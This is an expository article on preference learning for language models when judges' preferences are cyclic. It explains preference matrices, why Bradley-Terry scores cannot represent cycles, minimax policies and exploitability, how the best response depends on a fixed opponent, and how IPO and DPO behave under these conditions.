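# Maximizing win rate against a fixed opponent when preferences are cyclic

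## Win rates, preference cycles and the game between two policies

Preference learning is the stage of a language model's training that uses comparisons. A judge, who may be a person or another language model, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response that judges pick. Developers rely on comparisons largely because people find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one, as Zhou, Fazel and Du point out in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025).

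A simple target for such training is to win as often as possible against a fixed opponent, such as an earlier version of the same model. If a single quality score for each response determined every comparison, the choice of opponent would not matter, because the highest-scoring response would have the best chance of beating any opponent. But preferences can be cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors: response A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A model that has learned to beat one opponent may then lose to another. Researchers disagree about how much this matters and what to train for instead, and their arguments use definitions from statistics and game theory.

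### From comparisons to a preference matrix

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) divides comparison data into four parts: a source of prompts, two sources of responses (often the same model twice) and a judge's choice between the two responses. Whoever collects the data picks the prompts and the sources of responses, but the choices depend on the judges. When many judges compare the same two responses y and y′, the share who pick y estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers y to y′. A preference matrix is a table of these probabilities for every pair of responses.

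Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with the following hypothetical win rates. Each entry in the matrix shows how often the row's response beats the column's response.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| **B** | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| **C** | 60% | 30% | 50% |

A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. Every comparison has one winner, so the reverse win rates are 20%, 30% and 40%. By convention, a response compared with a copy of itself wins half the time.

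Real prompts have too many possible responses for anyone to fill in such a table. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) instead train a preference model, a neural network that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the matching entry. They suggest starting with a language model prompted to choose between two answers, then correcting it with human choices.

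A language model does not give the same response every time. It assigns a probability to each possible response, and in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning such a distribution is a policy, usually written π. The win rate of one policy against another is the probability that a judge prefers a response drawn from the first to a response drawn from the second:

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) · π′(y′) · P(y ≻ y′), summed over all pairs y, y′.

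A policy's win rate against an opponent is the average of the matrix entries, weighted by the probability of each pairing of responses. If one policy gives A and B half the time each, and its opponent gives B and C half the time each, four pairings are equally likely: A against B (80%), A against C (40%), B against B (50%) and B against C (70%). The first policy's win rate is the average of these, 60%, and its opponent's is 40%. The win rate over a set of prompts is the average of the win rates on each prompt.

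### How consistent judges produce a cycle

A circle of preferences may look like a sign of confused judges. It need not be. Take three judges, each with a firm ranking:

| | first | second | third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B | C |
| Judge 2 | B | C | A |
| Judge 3 | C | A | B |

Judges 1 and 3 put A above B, judges 1 and 2 put B above C, and judges 2 and 3 put C above A. A randomly chosen judge therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use it as their basic example of a preference that no scoring of responses can capture. They also prove that if no two responses are exactly tied, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so studying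 only three responses loses little generality.

The earlier matrix for A, B and C is more strongly cyclic than this, and judges with firm rankings could not have produced it alone. A ranking can include at most two of the preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because all three would form a cycle. If every judge has a ranking, the three probabilities can therefore add up to at most 2. The rotated rankings reach that limit, while the matrix's probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 2.1. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) states the same limit as P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) − P(A ≻ C) ≤ 1. For this matrix, the left-hand side is 1.1.

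So at least a tenth of the judges in the example must have cyclic preferences themselves. The example's numbers would result if 40% of judges ranked A, B, C, 20% ranked B, C, A, 30% ranked C, A, B, and the remaining 10% preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Judges with cyclic preferences do exist, at least among language models. Song and colleagues found substantial violations of transitivity in many of the 20 models they tested on choices between gambles.

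Evidence of a cycle among some responses does not rule out a Condorcet winner, which is a response that beats every other response more than half the time. Liu and colleagues give a matrix in which three responses beat one another in a circle, with win rates of 51%, 51% and 54%, while a fourth beats all three, with win rates of 53%, 52% and 51%. The example with A, B and C has no Condorcet winner because each response loses to one of the others.

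The other complication is that policies can form a cycle even when responses do not. Munos and colleagues show this with the numbers 1 to 9 as responses and a judge who always prefers the larger number. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9, although the judge prefers 9 to every other response. A cycle in a table of win rates between models is therefore weak evidence that the judges' preferences between individual responses are cyclic.

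### Why one score per response cannot represent a cycle

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does not work with the matrix. It boils the comparisons down to one score per response, trains a reward model to predict that score, and then trains the policy to produce responses that score well. The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

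P(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))],

where r(y) is the score of response y. Only the difference between the two scores counts. Equal scores give 50%, and the response with the higher score wins more than half the time.

A reward function r cannot represent a preference cycle. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each more than half the time, then r(A) must exceed r(B), r(B) must exceed r(C), and r(C) must exceed r(A), which is impossible.

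The Bradley-Terry model also constrains how strong the preferences can be. The odds that y beats y′ equal exp(r(y) − r(y′)), so odds multiply along a chain. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, so under the model A must beat C about 78% of the time. In the running example, the odds are 4 to 1 for A over B and 7 to 3 for B over C, which multiply to 28 to 3. A would therefore have to beat C about 90% of the time, but in the matrix it does so only 40% of the time.

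A different formula would not make a single score work for cyclic preferences. Liu and colleagues drop the exponential form and require only that, of any two responses, the one that most judges prefer has the higher score. They prove that, if there are no exact ties, such scores exist if and only if the preferences contain no cycle.

One can still fit Bradley-Terry scores to cyclic data, but Munos and colleagues prove that the scores depend on how often each response appears in the data. If both responses in each comparison come from the same mix, the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate against that mix, so the response with the highest average gets the highest score. When A, B and C are equally common in the data, their averages are about 57%, 47% and 47%, so A gets the highest score. If the judges and the matrix stay the same but A makes up 80% of the data and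 B and C 10% each, C averages 56% and A only 52%, so C gets the highest score.

### The game between two policies

Game theory offers a way to compare policies using the whole matrix. In this game, two players each choose a policy. The first player's payoff is P(π ≻ π′), the win rate of their policy π against the other player's policy π′, and the second player's payoff is P(π′ ≻ π). The payoffs always add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The game is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same policies and swapping policies swaps their payoffs. Any policy therefore has a win rate of exactly 50% against itself.

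Many authors subtract a constant from the payoffs and call the game zero-sum. This does not affect strategy, as Schmid notes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). The payoffs sum to a constant because they are plain win rates. Zhang and Ranganath point out that the sum is no longer constant if each player maximizes the average logarithm of the preference probability instead. They see no obvious reason to favour plain win rates, though most of the literature on cyclic preferences uses them.

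Training against a fixed opponent is a special case in which the second player has already chosen and never moves. Call that player's policy μ. A best response to μ is a policy with the highest possible win rate against it:

π is a best response to μ if P(π ≻ μ) ≥ P(π″ ≻ μ) for every policy π″.

There may be more than one. The definition involves a single opponent, and it places no condition on how π fares against anyone else.

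A minimax policy answers a more cautious question. For each policy, find the opponent against which it does worst and note the win rate there. A minimax policy is one for which this worst figure is as high as possible:

π* maximizes, over all π, the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Munos and colleagues call π* a Nash equilibrium, because when both players use it, neither can gain by switching. Other authors call it a von Neumann winner or a maximal lottery. A 1928 theorem by John von Neumann guarantees that such a policy exists and that its lowest win rate against any opponent is 50%.

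Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. It is the highest win rate that any opponent can reach against the policy, minus one half:

E(π) = [maximum over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π)] − 1/2.

Exploitability cannot be negative, because an opponent can always copy the policy and win half the time. If a model always answers with A, the best response is C, which wins 60% of the time, so the model's exploitability is 10 percentage points.

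Papers on preference learning more often report the duality gap. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) has the definition in plain win rates:

DualGap(π) = [maximum over π₁ of P(π₁ ≻ π)] − [minimum over π₂ of P(π ≻ π₂)].

The first term is the highest win rate that an opponent can achieve against π, and the second is the lowest win rate that π can have against an opponent. Since the two players' win rates add up to 1, the same opponent produces both terms, and the second equals 1 minus the first. Therefore DualGap(π) = 2 · E(π). For example, if the strongest opponent wins 60% of the time, π's worst win rate is 40%, and the gap is 20 points.

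The factor of two also holds with a KL penalty, which many training methods subtract from the score. This penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, typically the model before preference training. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a player's own penalty from its score and adds the opponent's. The two scores still add up to 1, so half the duality gap is still the strongest opponent's score minus one half. Because these scores include the penalties, they cannot be read as plain win rates.

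Papers define exploitability differently, so their published figures may not be comparable. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each player has a separate exploitability, and the duality gap is their sum. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software framework for research on games, takes the average over the two players, as Schmid does. In a symmetric game where both players use the same policy, this average equals E(π). *ApproxED* (2023) uses "exploitability" in a two-player constant-sum game to mean the duality gap. The model that always answers with A would have an exploitability of 10 points under the first two conventions and 20 under the third.

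## Why the winning response changes with the opponent

Researchers disagree about what to train for, but they agree on the mathematics of playing against a fixed opponent. For any such opponent, there is a single response that achieves the highest possible win rate when given every time. The best response depends on the opponent, unless the preferences meet a condition much stricter than having no cycles.

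### Why one response is enough

Grouping the terms of the win-rate formula by the policy's own responses gives its win rate against a fixed opponent μ:

P(π ≻ μ) = Σ π(y) · P(y ≻ μ), summed over all y,

where P(y ≻ μ) is the win rate against μ of a policy that always gives y.

As Munos and colleagues note, this expression is linear in π, so moving one percentage point of probability from one response to another changes the win rate by the same amount regardless of the rest of the policy. Because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it, a policy that always gives the response with the highest P(y ≻ μ) does at least as well as any mixture. A mixture can match it only by combining responses that tie for first place. Schmid proves that a deterministic best response also always exists in games with many moves.

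Suppose the opponent gives A 20% of the time, B 60% and C 20%. A's win rate is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.6 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 66%. The same calculation gives 48% for B and 40% for C. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B wins 57% of the time, so it would win more often by always answering A.

With a KL penalty, training doesn't put all the probability on one response, but it still shifts probability towards the responses that win most often against μ. Linearity also makes exploitability easier to calculate, because the strongest opponent of any policy can be a single response, so we only need to check the policy against each response in turn.

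### Three opponents, three winners

The table shows how A, B and C fare against three opponents. The preference matrix is the same for all three, and only the opponent's mix of responses changes.

| Opponent's shares of A, B and C | A wins | B wins | C wins | Best response | Loses to | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | **66%** | 48% | 40% | A | C (60%) | 0.10 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 50% | **56%** | 48% | B | A (80%) | 0.30 |
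| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 51% | 33% | **55%** | C | B (70%) | 0.20 |

In each row, the best response is the one that beats the opponent's most common answer. It loses to the remaining response, because the three responses form a cycle. The win rate in training does not indicate how badly it loses. B wins 56% against the second opponent and C wins 55% against the third, but B's exploitability is 30 points and C's is 20.

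The losses are the largest possible in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where every comparison has a certain outcome. If the opponent plays mostly scissors, the best response is to always play rock, which loses to paper every time. Its exploitability is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the maximum because no opponent can win more than 100% of the time.

Subtracting one row of the matrix from another shows where the best response changes. In the running example:

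- A does better than B if the opponent gives C less than half the time.
- A does better than C if the opponent gives B more than a sixth of the time.
- B does better than C if the opponent gives A less than a third of the time.

A small change in the opponent can therefore change which response is best. Against an opponent that plays A, B and C with shares of 0.30, 0.21 and 0.49, A wins 51.4% and B wins 50.8%. If two percentage points move from B to C, A wins 50.6% and B wins 51.2%. The highest available win rate falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but the best response switches from A to B, which is three times as exploitable.

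Replacing the opponent with the latest winner does not help either. The best response to a model that always gives A is C, the best response to C is B, and the best response to B is A again. Schmid proves that if such a sequence of best responses converges, it has reached a Nash equilibrium. This sequence cannot converge, because none of the three responses is a best response to itself.

### Training against the minimax policy

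The minimax policy is the obvious choice if we try to solve the problem by changing the opponent. In the example, it gives A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2. The best response changes at these same three values. In a cycle of three, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. B's win rate against C is 20 points above 50%, C's against A is 10 points above and A's against B is 30 points above, so the shares of A, B and C are in the ratio 2 to 1 to 3.

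Against this opponent, every response wins exactly half the time:

- A: 1/3 × 50% + 1/6 × 80% + 1/2 × 40% = 50%
- B: 1/3 × 20% + 1/6 × 50% + 1/2 × 70% = 50%
- C: 1/3 × 60% + 1/6 × 30% + 1/2 × 50% = 50%

Every response that a minimax policy uses wins exactly half the time against that policy. No response can win more than half the time against it, since the policy would then fall short of its guaranteed 50%. The policy also wins exactly half the time against itself, and that figure is the average of the win rates of the responses it uses. Since none is above 50% and they average 50%, they must all equal 50%. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) gives the general rule that, in a Nash equilibrium, all the options in a player's mix do equally well against the other player's mix, and no option does better.

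Every policy in the example is therefore a best response to the minimax policy, including one that always answers with B and loses to A 80% of the time. A learner that maximizes only win rate against this opponent gains nothing by choosing the minimax policy over always answering with B. If it tested each response in 1,000 comparisons, the measured win rates would typically be off by about 1.6 points, and each response would be equally likely to score highest by chance. A KL penalty would break the tie in favour of the reference policy, so the result would be only as safe as that policy.

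The same problem arises for any matrix without ties or a Condorcet winner. If a fixed opponent has only one best response, that policy always gives the same answer, and some other answer beats it more than half the time. If the opponent has several best responses, a safe policy may be among them, but they all have the same win rate, so maximizing win rate does not favor the safe one.

### The uniform opponent and the Borda winner

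A natural neutral opponent is one that gives every response equally often. A response's win rate against it is its average win rate over the whole list, so the best response is the one with the highest average, which is A in the example.

This method of choosing a winner is close to a voting rule called the Borda count. Each voter ranks the options, an option earns one point for every option ranked below it, and the option with the most points is the Borda winner. If judges have complete rankings, points and average win rates put the options in the same order. If they don't, the option with the highest average win rate is still called the Borda winner. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to an even mix of responses also put the Borda winner first. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) credits this result to Siththaranjan and colleagues. Standard RLHF can thus amount to playing against a uniform opponent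 without anyone having chosen that opponent.

The Borda winner can lose to another option even when there is no cycle. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2. Against a uniform opponent, red wins about 63% of the time and blue about 57%, so red is the best response. Yet three of the five people prefer blue to both red and green, which makes blue the Condorcet winner.

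*Jackpot!* calls the choice of red counterintuitive. One can defend the choice because nobody ranks red last and two people rank blue last. But always answering red has an exploitability of 10 points, compared with zero for always answering blue.

A uniform opponent is also not fully neutral, because its shares depend on how many wordings of each response are listed. Suppose the list has three wordings of C that judges treat as identical, and one wording each of A and B. A uniform choice among the five gives A, B and C shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. This is the second opponent in the earlier table, so the best response becomes B. The extra wordings of C change the winner from the least exploitable of the three responses to the most exploitable, even though no judge's opinion has changed.

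*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* reports evidence on how often the choice between a uniform opponent and a minimax policy matters. In 73.8% of its samples of 64 responses, the response with the highest average win rate also beat every other response in the sample more than half the time. The minimax policy then always gives that response too, so the two approaches agree. In the remaining samples, they may differ. Even when they agree, the best response to some other opponent may be different.

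### When one response is best against every opponent

The opponent stops mattering if one response does at least as well as every other response in every column of the matrix. Strong transitivity guarantees this. It requires an ordering in which a higher response beats a lower one at least half the time. In addition, whenever i ranks above j and j ranks above k,

P(i ≻ k) ≥ max{P(i ≻ j), P(j ≻ k)}.

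In words, the preference between two responses cannot weaken as they get further apart in the ordering. If response 1 beats response 2 60% of the time and response 2 beats response 3 70% of the time, then response 1 must beat response 3 at least 70% of the time.

*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) states the condition in a form that is more useful here: if i ranks above j, then i does at least as well as j against every response k. To derive this from the inequality above, consider where k might stand in the ordering:

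- If k ranks below j, the inequality says directly that P(i ≻ k) ≥ P(j ≻ k).
- If k is i, j or a response between them, then i wins at least half the time against k, and j wins at most half the time.
- If k ranks above i, the inequality says that k beats j at least as often as it beats i. So j wins against k no more often than i does.

The win rate against μ is a weighted average over the possible responses k. Since i does at least as well as j against each one, it does at least as well on average, whatever the weights:

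Σ μ(k) · P(i ≻ k) ≥ Σ μ(k) · P(j ≻ k).

The top response is therefore a best response to every opponent. By the same reasoning, no opponent can reverse the order of any two responses, although it can make them tie.

The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies strong transitivity. If i ranks above j and j above k, the score difference between i and k is the sum of the differences between i and j and between j and k, so it is at least as large as either. A larger difference means a higher probability of winning, so i beats k at least as often as i beats j or j beats k. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a study of how people choose, gives the same explanation for any model in which only the options' positions on a single scale matter. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) states that Thurstone's model, an older alternative to Bradley-Terry, also satisfies strong transitivity.

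Zhang and Ranganath prove that, for Bradley-Terry preferences, the same policies are optimal against every opponent, even if the objective replaces each preference probability with an increasing function of it, such as its logarithm. Comparing rows shows that part of this result also holds under strong transitivity. If i's entry is at least as large as j's in every column, it remains so after any increasing transformation, so the top response stays optimal.

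Strong transitivity is a weaker condition than the Bradley-Terry model. In the example with 60% and 70%, it requires only that the third probability be at least 70%, whereas Bradley-Terry requires about 78%. A poor Bradley-Terry fit is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the winning response depends on the opponent.

This assumes that the learner can choose any policy, including one that always gives the top response. Munos and colleagues show that when the choice is restricted, the policy with the highest average score can lose to another allowed policy more than half the time. Their example has three responses that fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly: a strong one, a middling one and a weak one. The strong response beats the middling one 82% of the time and the weak one 90% of the time, and the middling response beats the weak one 67% of the time. The policy must give the weak response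 exactly twice as often as the strong one. Under this constraint, the policy with the highest average score never gives the middling response, but always giving the middling response beats it 50.5% of the time.

With their numbers, the better choice also depends on the opponent. Against an opponent that always gives the weak response, always giving the middling response wins 67% of the time, while mixing the weak and strong responses in the required ratio wins 63%. Against an opponent that always gives the strong response, the mixture wins 23% of the time and the middling response wins 18%. Munos and colleagues point out that a heavy KL penalty can impose much the same restriction.

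### Why the absence of cycles is not enough

An ordering alone does not make the opponent irrelevant. Consider three responses with these win rates:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| **2** | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| **3** | 40% | 0% | 50% |

There is no cycle, because response 1 beats both of the others and response 2 beats response 3. Against an opponent that always gives response 3, though, response 2 is best. It wins every time, while response 1 wins only 60% of the time. A model trained against that opponent would learn to give response 2, which loses 90% of the time to response 1. The model's exploitability would be 40 points, more than that of any single response in the cyclic example.

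The matrix violates strong transitivity, which would require response 1 to beat response 3 every time, as response 2 does. Response 3 is the weakest, and 2 beats it more often than 1 does. In this matrix, that makes 2 the best response to any opponent that gives 3 more than half the time. If the opponent gives 3 less than half the time, the best response is 1.

Moderate transitivity, a condition of intermediate strength that replaces the maximum in the inequality with the minimum, is not enough either. If 1 beats 2 in 60% of comparisons, 2 beats 3 in 90%, and 1 beats 3 in 70%, the condition holds because 70% exceeds 60%, the smaller of the other two figures. The best response to 3 is still 2, even though 1 beats 2.

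The colour example shows that ordinary disagreement can violate strong transitivity. Each of the five people has a consistent ranking, and the majority preferences form an ordering: blue, red, green. But everyone prefers red to green, while only three of the five prefer blue to green. An option that a majority likes best and a minority likes least can easily do worse against weak options than one that everybody finds acceptable. So even when the data contain no cycles, the choice of opponent can still change which response has the highest win rate.

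### How the sampling distribution changes the ranking

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves several theorems about how much the opponent can change the outcome. The paper studies Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. Both responses in each comparison are sampled from the same distribution μ. With unlimited data, IPO maximizes the win rate against μ minus a KL penalty, so μ is both the source of the training data and the fixed opponent.

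The theorems assume that μ gives every response nonzero probability and that the reference policy is uniform. The trained policy then gives higher probability to responses with higher win rates against μ. With any other reference policy, the results apply to how much training raises or lowers each response's probability relative to the reference.

For any sampling distribution μ chosen in advance, Chen and colleagues construct a three-response preference matrix in which IPO makes another response more probable than the Condorcet winner. If μ is uniform, response 1 beats each of the others about 58% of the time, and response 2 beats response 3 about 92% of the time. Response 2 then has a higher average win rate than response 1, 61% to 56%, although it loses to response 1 directly. These preferences form an ordering, so the failure does not require a cycle.

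IPO does better when the sampling distribution μ can depend on the preferences. For any preference matrix with a Condorcet winner, some μ makes IPO rank that response first. The proof uses a μ that almost always samples the Condorcet winner. Against this response, the winner itself scores 50% and every other response scores less, so the winner still ranks first if the other responses have a small enough share of the probability.

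When there is no Condorcet winner, a similar result holds for the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside the group more than half the time. Some μ makes every member of the Smith set more probable than every non-member. Such a μ can keep poor responses from ranking above a cycle, but the theorem does not help in choosing among the responses within one. In the running example, it does not help in choosing among A, B and C, because all three are in the Smith set.

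Choosing such a distribution requires knowing the preferences that training is supposed to discover. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating them from comparisons first, but leave the method to future work. They also argue that suitable distributions are plausible in practice, because people and well-trained models tend to produce good responses more often than a uniform sampler. This is a reason to prefer a strong opponent to a weak one, but a strong opponent isn't guaranteed to be suitable, because the proof for a Condorcet winner needs a distribution concentrated enough on that response.

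Even without cycles, the best response can rank low in win rate against μ if μ is poorly chosen. For any number of responses K greater than two, Chen and colleagues give an ordering in which the best response can take any position from first to second-last, depending on μ. The best response beats each of the others narrowly, while each of the others beats everything below it almost every time. Suppose there are four responses, numbered from best to worst, and the narrow wins are 55% and the wide ones 95%. If μ almost always gives response 4, then responses 2 and 3 win about 95% of the time and response 1 only about 55%, so response 1 comes third.

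For some orderings of the responses, no sampling distribution μ gives win rates that rank them in that order. This can happen with only four responses. Suppose response 1 beats 2 and 3 75% of the time and ties with 4, response 2 always beats 3 and beats 4 75% of the time, and response 3 beats 4 62.5% of the time. Then 1 ranks at least as high as 2 only if μ produces 1 or 2 at least half the time. But 3 ranks at least as high as 4 only if μ produces 1 or 2 at most a third of the time, so no μ can satisfy both conditions.

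Chen and colleagues prove that, under strong transitivity, IPO keeps the responses in the right order for every sampling distribution. The proof uses the same comparison of rows as above. The opponent can still affect how strongly the trained policy favours the better responses. They also prove that moving μ towards higher-ranked responses widens the gap between two responses i and j if i's advantage over j is concentrated near the top of the ranking. The precise condition is that, for every m, the average of i's win rate minus j's against the top m responses is at least as large as the average against all responses.

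In the strongly transitive case, response 1 beats response 2 60% of the time, response 2 beats response 3 70% of the time, and response 1 beats response 3 75% of the time. Response 1 does better than response 2 by 10 points against response 1, 10 points against response 2 and 5 points against response 3, so the condition holds. Against an opponent that plays responses 1, 2 and 3 with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, response 1's win rate is 7 points higher than response 2's. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the difference grows to 9.5 points, and the trained policy favours response 1 more strongly.

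The condition fails for responses 2 and 3. Response 2's advantage over response 3 is 15 points against response 1 and 20 points against each of the others, so the same change of opponent narrows the gap from 19.5 points to 17. Chen and colleagues show that the condition holds among the leading responses if preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model in which a few good, clearly separated responses are far better than a long tail of poor ones. In that setting, sampling more from the good responses makes the policy better at distinguishing them but its answers less diverse.

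## The case for optimizing against a fixed opponent

Preference data records comparisons between responses, so it can only show how good a model is relative to something else. Supporters of a fixed opponent accept this and specify what the model is compared with. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a new model improves on the current one can measure the new model's win rate against it. The win rate against another opponent may differ, but this isn't a problem because the developer's question is only about the current model.

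### Two conditions that single out win rate

Zhang and Ranganath give this view a formal basis. They consider any rule that takes a model, a set of prompts, a judge and an opponent, which they call the anchor, and returns one number. They say a rule is grounded in the preference data if it meets two conditions.

The first, preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, where there is one prompt, the model always gives the response y, and the anchor always gives y₀. The score must then equal h(P(y ≻ y₀)) for some strictly increasing function h, so a higher chance of winning means a higher score. Preference-consistency doesn't fix h, so the score could be the probability itself or, for instance, the logarithm of the odds.

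The second, prevalence-consistency, requires the score to weight each comparison by how often it comes up. If a model follows one policy 30% of the time and another 70% of the time, its score must be 30% of the first policy's score plus 70% of the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of anchors.

Win rate follows quickly. Every policy is a mixture of policies that always give the same response, and so is every anchor. Breaking both into their parts, one prompt at a time, leaves only simple cases. The first condition gives the score in each simple case, and the second gives the weights for adding them up. For a single prompt, the result is

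score(π) = Σ π(y) · μ(y₀) · h(P(y ≻ y₀)), summed over all pairs y, y₀.

If h leaves probabilities unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. Zhang and Ranganath prove that no other kind of rule meets both conditions. Without the first condition, a model could score well while giving only responses that judges reject. Without the second, the score could depend on responses that the model almost never gives. They criticize ranking accuracy for this second problem, because it is usually computed on stored pairs of responses that the model may be unlikely to produce.

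The theorem leaves open the choice of h and the anchor. Changing h can change the winner even when the opponent stays the same. Against an opponent that gives A, B and C with shares of 0.30, 0.19 and 0.51, B has the highest win rate, 51.2% to A's 50.6%. If h is the log-odds, A comes first, with an average of 0.06 to B's 0.02. Zhang and Ranganath leave the choice of anchor to the user.

### From a grounded score to a training target

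Zhang and Ranganath argue that if win rate is the right measure, it should also be the training objective. They name two advantages. Any improvement in the objective is an improvement in win rate, which they call win rate-correspondence, and the best solution has the highest possible win rate, which they call win rate-consistency. Both hold trivially when the objective is win rate itself, but some popular methods lack them.

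Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses, which trains a model to imitate the winners in its data, lacks both. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, if the model starts as a copy of the opponent, this training raises its win rate above 50% by only twice the variance of the responses' win rates. In the running example with a uniform opponent, the new policy would answer A 38% of the time and B and C 31% of the time each. It would win 50.4% of the time, while always answering A would win 56.7%.

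Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the Bradley-Terry model to train the policy without a separate reward model. It lacks win rate-correspondence because its loss can fall when the policy ranks two responses in the data correctly, even as the policy shifts probability to bad responses outside the data.

These are good reasons to prefer win rate to some other proxy. They are weaker reasons to prefer a fixed opponent to a worst-case one, because prevalence-consistency rules out worst-case measures from the start. It requires a mixture's score to be the average of its parts' scores, but a mixture can be much less exploitable than its parts. In the running example, the exploitabilities of A, B and C (10, 30 and 20 points) average 18.3 points under the minimax policy's weights, but the minimax policy itself has zero exploitability.

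The averaging is defensible because each user sees one response, each judge compares one pair, and the results over many users are an average of these encounters. This defense holds as long as the opponent's responses do not depend on the policy, as with a stored set of responses. It does not cover an opponent that can react to the policy, which is the case a minimax policy protects against.

Zhang and Ranganath also don't require the anchor to stay fixed, since they count games in which the anchor maximizes its own win rate as a form of win-rate optimization. Their theorem therefore supports measuring models by win rate, but the case for keeping the opponent fixed has to rest on the comparison the developer cares about and the practical advantages in training.

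### IPO as a softened best response

Identity Preference Optimization is the main training method with a fixed opponent. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from the win rate minus a KL penalty with weight τ. For one prompt, writing w(y) for P(y ≻ μ), the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · w(y) − τ · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

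where π_ref is the reference policy. Since w(y) equals τ times the logarithm of exp(w(y)/τ), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −τ · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/τ))].

The denominators do not add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/τ) / Z.

The objective then becomes

J(π) = τ · log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy. Its probability for each response is the reference probability times exp(win rate/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

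This is a softened version of the best response. Take the opponent that gives A, B and C with shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, against which they win 66%, 48% and 40% of the time, and let the reference policy be uniform:

| Penalty weight τ | A | B | C | Win rate against the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 32% | 30% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 13% | 6% | 62.0% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 66.0% |

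At τ = 0.1, a 10-point lead in win rate multiplies a response's odds over another by about 2.7. As τ approaches zero, the probability of answering A approaches 1.

Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, training can change those odds by a factor of at most exp(1/τ). DPO has no such limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider two responses, where the first always beats the second. The Bradley-Terry model can match this only with an infinite difference in scores, so DPO drives the second response's probability to zero however large the penalty weight. With a uniform reference and a uniform opponent, IPO gives the first response 62% of the time at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1.

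The difference matters when data are scarce. A response with a true win rate of 80% will win three comparisons in a row about half the time, and will then appear to win every time. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) likewise credits IPO with limiting over-optimization and with allowing non-transitive preferences. The second advantage is limited because IPO's solution, though well defined when preferences are cyclic, still depends on μ.

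### What the loss on pairs does with a cycle

Computing every w(y) would be impractical, and IPO avoids it. In the ratio of two responses' optimal probabilities, Z cancels:

log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] − log[π*(y′) / π_ref(y′)] = [w(y) − w(y′)] / τ.

Training therefore has to raise y relative to y′ in proportion to the difference between their win rates. For each stored pair with a winner y_w and a loser y_l, IPO uses the squared loss

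( log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2τ) )².

Each comparison pushes the winner's gap over the loser towards the same target, 1/(2τ). Over many comparisons of the same two responses, wins and losses partly cancel, so the average target is (P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2)/τ. In the running example, this is 0.3/τ for A over B, 0.2/τ for B over C and 0.1/τ for C over A.

No policy can meet all three targets, because the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero and the targets add up to 0.6/τ. With a uniform opponent, the least-squares compromise puts A 0.1/τ above both B and C, which matches A's 10-point lead in average win rate. Each gap then misses its target by 0.2/τ. IPO therefore keeps the part of the preferences reflected in average win rates and discards the cyclic part.

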